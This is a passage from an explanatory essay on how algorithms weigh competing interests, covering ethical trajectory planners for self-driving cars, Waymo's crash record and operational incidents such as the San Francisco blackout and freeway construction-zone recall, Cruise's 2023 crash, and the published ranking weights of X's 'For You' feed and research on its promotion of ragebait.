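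A blog post summarising the paper, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), gives an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes and hits them, each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. In either case, the others have a 99% chance. Leben's algorithm compares the lowest chance of survival under each option and brakes, because 5% is higher than 1%. On average, about 3.8 people die, compared with about one if the car swerved.

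If the two low figures were swapped, the car would swerve. The decision depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is a lot of precision to expect from an estimate made moments before a crash. The rule also favours whoever is most likely to die, so it could reward people for failing to protect themselves. According to the blog post, this incentive is weak because such crashes are rare and precautions help in all other crashes.

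Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues that Leben's algorithm does not follow from Rawls, because in Rawls's theory people apply the principles to particular cases only after the veil of ignorance is lifted. Keeling also objects that maximin ignores how many pedestrians suffer lifelong injuries to save one passenger's life. Leben replied that such a case is very unlikely, and that he would rather be one of the injured pedestrians than the passenger who dies. Feldhaus's *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2026) points out that not everyone shares that preference. Feldhaus agrees that Leben misreads Rawls in several places but still thinks the approach is worth developing.

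In the cyclist example, Leben's rule would pick path B. But people with an equal chance of being the cyclist or the occupant would face an average risk of 2.5 on that path and only 2 on path C, so they would seem to have good reason to prefer C. The economist John Harsanyi made this kind of objection to Rawls in the 1970s. The objection is more persuasive for everyday driving, such as overtaking, than for a single crash, because many people are cyclists on some days and passengers on others.

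### A planner with five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to combine several rules in one planner for ordinary traffic. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2023.

The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using a statistical model fitted to American crash records. The main input is how abruptly a collision would change each person's speed, which depends on the masses of whatever collides. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes almost 17 times as much as the car's. Other inputs are the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person. Age and gender are deliberately excluded.

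The planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*. This limit cannot be zero, because the car would then never move. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. The planner may exceed the limit only when no other path is available, and it then ignores comfort and travel time until it finds a path within the limit.

The remaining four principles enter the cost function:

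risk cost = *w*(B) × *J*(B) + *w*(E) × *J*(E) + *w*(M) × *J*(M) − *w*(B) × *J*(R)

- *J*(B), the Bayes term, is the average risk to everyone.
- *J*(E), the equality term, is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- *J*(M), the maximin term, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *J*(R), the responsibility term, reduces the weight on people who create risk, for example by breaking traffic rules. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their vehicles' mass. The reduction is never complete, so the planner never disregards anyone's safety entirely.

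With only the Bayes term, this planner would take path C past the cyclist. Adding the equality term would switch it to path B if that term had more than a quarter of the Bayes term's weight.

The equality term can also favour a path that makes risks more equal by raising the safer person's risk without lowering anyone else's, which philosophers call the levelling-down problem. Suppose B were unavailable, and the alternative to C exposed both people to a risk of 3. That path is worse for the occupant and no better for the cyclist. But if the Bayes and equality terms had equal weights and the other two terms were the same for both paths, its cost would be 3, against 4 for C, and the planner would choose it.

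Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving all its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower than under the selfish planner, while the car's own risks were similar.

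In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They also had to leave out responsibility, because the other simulated road users did not react to the car. The study therefore supports the claim that engineers can shift *estimated* risk, but provides little evidence that fewer cyclists would be hurt.

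Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights and the risk limit, much as Rahwan's algorithmic social contract would require. But they also say that individual users may want different settings and that it is important to let them choose. If "users" means car owners, those aims conflict, because an owner who lowers the weight on cyclists is choosing on the cyclists' behalf.

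### Whose estimate of the risk?

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise this planner for estimating every risk from the car's own point of view. They give the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car's sensors may show that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver has not seen the car coming and cannot predict what it will do.

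Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates the risk of each encounter from both sides. An *egoistic* version minimises the risk from the car's perspective, an *altruistic* one minimises it from everyone else's, and a *collective* one averages the two. They tested these versions in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk cost of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger.

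At a merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements and slowed down to wait for a wider one when they could not, so it was not always more cautious. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage, and the simulated drivers again did not react to the car. The percentages therefore show a promising tradeoff in simulation, but the tradeoff may be worse in real traffic.

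### Approving of one car and buying another

Even if engineers can build a car that accepts more risk to protect others, customers may not want it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans about this in six online surveys, published in *Science* in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

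Participants were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers. This is a social dilemma, in which people wanted others to buy cars that minimised deaths but preferred to ride in one that put its passengers first.

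Governments could require every self-driving car to minimise deaths, but survey participants mostly opposed that too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation might therefore increase deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often overall. The surveys are weak evidence for that prediction because they asked people about a product almost nobody had used, in scenarios where death was certain. Bonnefon and colleagues also cautioned that opinions might change.

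A later German survey looked at small risks rather than certain death. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people to position a self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. The middle was safest for the self-driving car, but on average participants moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps on a 99-step scale for each extra passenger. The shift was about the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though the difference could have been due to chance.

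Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, which might ease the social dilemma. The difference could also come from the question, because Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive. The Americans had also given selfless answers about what was moral, even when they imagined being on board, and the conflict appeared only when they considered what to buy. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with participants' own money at stake.

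### When a neural network learns to drive

All of these planners have a cost function that someone can read and change. An *end-to-end* system instead uses a neural network, trained on large amounts of driving, to turn sensor data more or less directly into a path. Tesla and the British company Wayve have adopted this approach. Such a network contains millions or billions of numbers that engineers also call "weights", but none of them represents the importance of a cyclist's safety.

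A self-driving car still divides risk among people on the road even if nobody deliberately decides how. A network that imitates human drivers learns how much room they give cyclists, a distance those drivers chose from inside a car. The European expert group attributes part of the present inequality in road safety to how humans drive, and a network that imitates them would reproduce that part.

Engineers can still influence the balance. They can choose which drivers the network imitates, or train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. A larger penalty for passing too close would then have some of the same effect as a larger *w*. They can also have the network generate several paths and use a conventional cost function to choose between them. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive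 Urban Driving* (2025) describes a growing body of research that combines learning with formal control methods in this way.

These controls are less direct than a number in a formula. Doubling a penalty during training will not necessarily double the room a cyclist gets, and may change the car's behaviour in other situations. Goodall favoured explicit risk calculations over machine learning partly because, after a crash, investigators could trace the car's calculations and adjust the values responsible.

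With a learned system, testers would have to infer the values from how the car drives. If it nearly always took path C past the cyclist, the weight on the occupant could be anywhere between a quarter and two-thirds. Testers could narrow that range by varying the cyclist's speed and the amount of oncoming traffic, provided they had reliable estimates of the risk on each path. If the public wanted a lower weight, engineers would have to retrain the network and repeat the tests.

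## What happens when one system drives thousands of cars?

Testers can find out how a neural network treats other road users only by watching it drive a great many miles. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has by far the longest public record of driving without a human at the wheel in the United States. Its robotaxis now give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

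When a human driver learns from a near miss, only that person's driving improves. Waymo can update every car it owns, so the whole fleet can benefit from one mistake, but the same update can also introduce a new fault in every car.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 or so that human drivers would have had. These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo.

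Earlier studies found similar reductions over shorter distances. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues covered the first 7.1 million miles. It found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than human drivers' and its rate of police-reported crashes 55% lower, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second peer-reviewed paper, on 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

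Insurance claims are a different test because they do not depend on what drivers tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's advantage. Waymo employees helped to write all three studies.

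### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

A crash rate is just a number of crashes divided by a number of miles. The hard part is finding a human rate that measures the same thing. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while human drivers never report about 60% of their damage-only crashes to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and builds its benchmark in four steps:

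1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's own rate is of the second kind.
3. It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.
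4. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The last step is a weighted average:

adjusted benchmark = sum over areas *a* of [*s*(*a*) × *h*(*a*)]

Here *s*(*a*) is the share of Waymo's miles in area *a*, and *h*(*a*) is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving there, its adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2 would be 29% below the city's average and 58% below the adjusted benchmark.

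The adjustment is fair, since a downtown taxi should not have to match a suburban commuter's safety record. But the headline percentages depend on choices like this one. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver would be. It is still the right comparison for estimating Waymo's effect on a city's roads, because it reflects how people actually drive.

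### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that self-driving car companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as when a parking gate touched a car. They then judged from each remaining description whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

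Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed that test, even counting the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymos were in 64 of them, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same regions, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The judgements were subjective and the paper is still a preprint, but it supports Waymo's main claim without using Waymo's benchmark.

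The two methods differ most in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Their figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland, and they did not adjust it for unreported crashes or for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's reported rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below theirs. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate even in the second comparison, which counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes.

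Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). A good result for Waymo is therefore not evidence that robotaxis in general are safe.

### Who becomes safer?

Waymo's figures let us see which road users benefit. The table shows injury crashes over the full 271.3 million miles.

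| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

People outside the car gain a great deal. This matters because the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggested that customers would want cars that put passengers first. But a car that brakes early and can't be distracted by a phone protects both passengers and people outside, so most of the improvement requires no sacrifice from either group.

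For cyclists, the evidence comes mainly from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Their data included only one crash with a pedestrian, too few to draw any conclusion from.

Airbag data roughly suggest that Waymo's cars make crashes less of a risk both for the people in them and for people in other vehicles, but that the people in the Waymo benefit more. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% rarer than for a human-driven car. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which only another vehicle's airbag went off. Waymo had 0.24 of these per million miles, compared with 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of about 56%.

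Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle cases that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other driver hit the Waymo. When a driver runs into the back of a Waymo, the airbag in the car behind is the most likely to go off, so airbags going off in other cars do not prove that the software favours its passengers.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis having fewer people in them. A Waymo never carries a driver, and 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample were empty. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused injuries. Empty seats therefore explain only a small part of the result.

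### A driver that keeps changing

Several researchers objected in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that an average over many years mixes different versions of the software. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said companies should "reset the odometer" after every major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo had to recall its cars because they were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused the problem. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly, but said every major update goes through rigorous testing.

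Waymo defends the pooled figures by arguing that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. It also notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. Both points are correct, and they make it unlikely that the good average hides years of bad driving, but they do not guarantee that the next version will be as safe as the last.

In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, if an update made its cars no better than human drivers, they would have about 13 injury crashes a week instead of two or three, and the change would be obvious within a week or two. They would have a serious crash only about every ten days, so it might take more than a month to be confident that the rate of serious crashes had risen. Waymo can shorten these delays by studying near misses, and reduce the danger by trying each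 update on a few cars first.

Waymo cars have not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Zipper reported that they had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, and quoted a Berkeley researcher who concluded that this was worse than the American average of one death for every 80 million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that this compares vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes with total deaths. When a fatal crash involves several vehicles, the first measure counts it once for each vehicle, while the second counts each death only once. Measured by involvement, human-driven vehicles travel about 56 million miles per fatal crash, and Waymo cars had travelled about 64 million. In one of the two Waymo crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars in which a Waymo was waiting.

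Two events cannot show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need another nine years to reach that total. The Argument is right that nobody should wait that long, since a car with far fewer serious crashes will very probably cause fewer deaths. Zipper concluded that we don't know whether a robotaxi is less likely to crash. For Waymo, that conclusion was too sceptical when he wrote it, and the IIHS study has since weakened it further.

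### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major intersections.

Remote assistance was part of the cause. A Waymo that encounters something unusual can send a request to a human agent, who gives it more information about the scene. This is a human-in-the-loop (HITL) arrangement, except that a small staff serves a whole fleet. The software was already programmed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from an agent before proceeding. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

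An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose there are 800 cars and enough agents to answer 20 questions a minute. On a normal day each car asks one question an hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, and nobody waits long. In a blackout each moving car asks one every ten minutes, so 80 questions arrive in the first minute. Within five minutes more than 200 cars are waiting, and the last one in the queue will wait over ten minutes. The agents work as fast as before, but there are too few of them to keep up when so many cars need help at the same time.

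Hiring enough agents for a blackout would have shortened the queue, but most of them would have had little to do on other days. To make the fleet more resilient, Waymo instead prepared an update that would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively and rely less on the human in the loop.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system would cope with the next emergency. Zipper quotes the journalist Junko Yoshida, who wrote that no one seems to know how many remote staff there are for each robotaxi. The outside auditor TÜV SÜD concluded that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practices. But the cars' performance in the blackout suggests that those practices did not allow for an event on this scale.

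### Construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reproduced a post by a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" and described a Waymo driving through cones and away from the police. Waymo suspended its freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. The remedy was new software meant to handle closures and construction better, so no car had to go to a garage. Freeway rides began to return at the end of July.

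The remedy did not work well enough. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, in a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department's spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited their "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May.

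The order became public on 17 November. It applied only to California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. According to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, the state will lift its restrictions when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

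Waymo said that nobody was hurt in November and no vehicles collided, so the incidents add nothing to its injury figures. Those figures exclude freeways anyway, because the company has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The DMV therefore had to judge the danger from what the cars did. That seems reasonable, because workers in a closed lane often have little more than a row of cones between them and the traffic. Waiting for enough injuries to calculate a rate would have left those workers exposed to the danger.

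Because of the ban, some passengers will now take the same freeways in cars with human drivers, and they will be less safe if Waymo's cars drive as well on freeways as they do on streets. Human drivers also enter construction zones, and the DMV's statement did not compare how often they and Waymo's cars do so. But unlike the passengers, who chose to travel, the workers had no say in whether to share their workplace with cars that don't reliably detect cones.

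The year's events also show the limits of fixing a fleet with software updates. Waymo could install its June update on thousands of cars far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. But an update corrects only what engineers have understood and tested, and any shortcoming in it affects every car. The three Waymos that entered the same closure on Route 101 probably misread it for the same reason.

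### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its business after one crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, but then began pulling over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it is normally sensible to move out of traffic. Every Cruise car had the same rule, and the company recalled 950 of them to change it.

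California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Regulators also fined the company after finding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

Cruise's average record was poor as well. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. The comparison used only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but later data have supported the result for Waymo.

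California has treated Waymo less harshly than Cruise. Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars anywhere in the state, while Waymo was barred only from freeways, where its fault had appeared. The difference makes sense because Waymo has a better record and its freeway incidents injured nobody. The limited ban also lets most riders keep a service that appears to be safer than the alternatives.

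### Does average safety settle the matter for a city?

For a city choosing between Waymo's present service and none, the crash figures strongly favor the service. Over 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area, Waymo's benchmark implies about 500 fewer injury crashes, and the harsh comparison with the IIHS benchmark still implies about 50 fewer. Occasional traffic jams would have to do a lot of damage to outweigh that reduction.

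Those benefits could shrink if robotaxis greatly increased the amount of driving. Waymo says total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but its figures imply a much higher threshold. If robotaxis have an 82% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, they would have to drive more than five and a half miles to cause as many as humans do in one. The calculation is less favourable if passengers switch from buses or trains, which are safer than cars.

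But crash rates leave out other problems for a city, such as a stalled robotaxi that delays a fire engine or one that drives past a police cordon. The number of cars that stall at once also matters more than the average, because a hundred cars stalling together, as theories of shared errors would predict, can close a district to emergency vehicles. San Francisco also has to plan for an earthquake, which could cut the power and overload the mobile network just when rescuers most need clear streets.

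Under California rules announced in April 2026, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company an electronic request to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains. That should help at a fire or a crime scene, but it would help less in a blackout, when the cars officials want to move may already be waiting for instructions.

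San Francisco bears the disruption from Waymo's cars but can neither allow nor ban them, because the state of California issues the permits. The choice The Argument presents to cities, between allowing Waymo and banning it, also leaves out other options. A regulator could keep nearly all of the safety benefit while requiring a company to have enough remote staff for a citywide power cut, to take cars off the road when the queue of questions grows too long, and to report every emergency vehicle its cars delay, as it now reports every injury.

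## How does a feed algorithm choose what people see?

Social media operators predict how each user will respond to each post, decide how much each kind of response is worth, and put the posts with the highest expected value at the top. They use this value as a proxy for the quality of the feed, which has no measure as clear as crashes are for self-driving cars.

The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called it the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. Other large platforms use the same general method but keep most of their current settings secret.

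### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

"For You" is the feed that X users see by default. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the code in detail, describe roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, it represents the user's past activity and each post as lists of numbers, and looks for posts whose numbers best match the user's.
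2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or containing words that the user has blocked.
3. For each remaining post, it predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. It makes about 60 such predictions per post.
4. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It adjusts the scores, mainly to add variety, and sorts the posts.
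6. It takes the top 50, removes any that fail a final check for problems such as spam or violence, and shows about 35.

The fourth step is the feed's objective function:

score(post) = sum over actions *a* of [*w*(*a*) × *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the user takes action *a*, and *w*(*a*) is the weight the operator gives that action. The formula has the same form as a self-driving car's cost function, except that the feed picks the highest scores and the car picks the lowest cost.

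Suppose either of two posts could go at the top of someone's feed. Post P is a friend's holiday photo, and post Q is a stranger's provocative remark about politics.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Q | 4% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.64 |

P ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight. Q overtakes it once a reply counts for more than 1.2 likes, and leads by a wide margin when a reply counts for ten. Better predictions could not settle which order is right, just as they could not settle the weights for a self-driving car.

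An operator can test different sets of weights on groups of users and keep the set that makes people spend the most time on the platform, but that means someone has chosen time spent as the goal.

### The weights X published

X released its actual weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
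| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply counts ten times as much as a like, as in the example, so Q would outrank P by 0.32 to 0.10. The ratio was higher in 2023, when Twitter weighted a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

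The weights in the August code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Many readers misunderstood this and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note the next day to correct them. Antipov explains that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. The average report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds.

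The negative weights can still decide which post ranks higher when scores are close. If the model gave Q an unusually high 0.1% chance of being reported, Q's score would fall from 0.32 to about 0.09 and P would rank above it. The formula therefore penalises offensive posts only if offended users are likely to report, mute or block, and it promotes them if those users are more likely to argue.

After adding up the score, the system multiplies it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third about 44%. The system can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, which gives newcomers a chance to be noticed.

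### What language models changed

Ranking models used to depend on clues that engineers chose by hand, such as how often a user had liked the same author before. X reports that it has eliminated all of these. It now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok-1. The model takes in a history of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and predicts what the user will do with a new post, much as a chatbot's transformer takes in a sequence of words and predicts the next one.

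X also uses a separate set of AI programs, called Grox, to sort posts into categories and look for spam and rule-breaking. Older systems could do some of this, but language models make it practical to rank posts by what they mean as well as by how people react to them.

The change has made the feed harder to inspect in one respect. A reader of the code can see that a reply has a weight of 5, but not why the model gives a certain user a 6% chance of replying. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argued that Elon Musk, X's owner, no longer needs programmers to write a right-wing slant into the algorithm, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That claim can't be confirmed or refuted from the published code. But even if the model predicted angry replies perfectly, those predictions would not affect the ranking if X gave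 replies no weight, so the company remains responsible for how it uses them.

### Posts that clash with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's feed matches what its users care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They also installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts they have chosen. The researchers then labelled the values that each post expressed.

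Posts from followed accounts generally reflected the user's values. But the more a post conflicted with those values, the more likely the algorithm was to promote it. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers wrote that the algorithm most favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

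The researchers traced the mismatch to replies. Most interactions were likes, and people often engaged with posts that fitted their values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. X promoted posts that were more like the ones users had replied to than the ones they had liked. Someone who argues with a post about immigration, for example, will probably see more posts like it.

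The promoted content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats disagreed more strongly with the posts they replied to, so their replies led the algorithm to show them more opposing content. Epstein also told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing posts. American conservatives tend to care more than liberals about tradition and security, so if X showed everyone more posts about those values, the feed would match Democrats' values less well even if their replies had no effect on it.

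The study was observational, so it cannot prove that a lower weight on replies would have fixed the mismatch. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the researchers' explanation. He responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He added that this was no longer true because X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

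The published code contains a change of this kind, though it is smaller than Bier's phrase suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, when two users follow each other and the post is an original. In the earlier example, the score of the friend's photo P would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. That is just above the stranger's remark Q, which would score 0.24 after the reduction for accounts the user doesn't follow. The change could plausibly do what Bier described, but the evidence for the size of the drop is his own statement.

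### What people click on and what they say they want

Economists distinguish between *revealed* preferences, which are what people choose, and *stated* preferences, which are what people tell a researcher they want. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked users about tweets from the platform's engagement-based timeline and from a chronological one.

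Users only slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked. They preferred its political picks less, and those tweets tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. Milli and colleagues conclude that this timeline served users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly on politics.

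A like is much better evidence than a reply that someone wanted to see a post, but until recently X gave a like a tenth of the weight it gave almost any reply. A person may reply to an insult because leaving it unanswered feels worse, and still wish they had never seen it. An operator could argue that people flatter themselves in surveys, and that someone who asks for serious news but reads gossip really wants gossip. This is sometimes true, but it is a poor reason to give replies so much weight.

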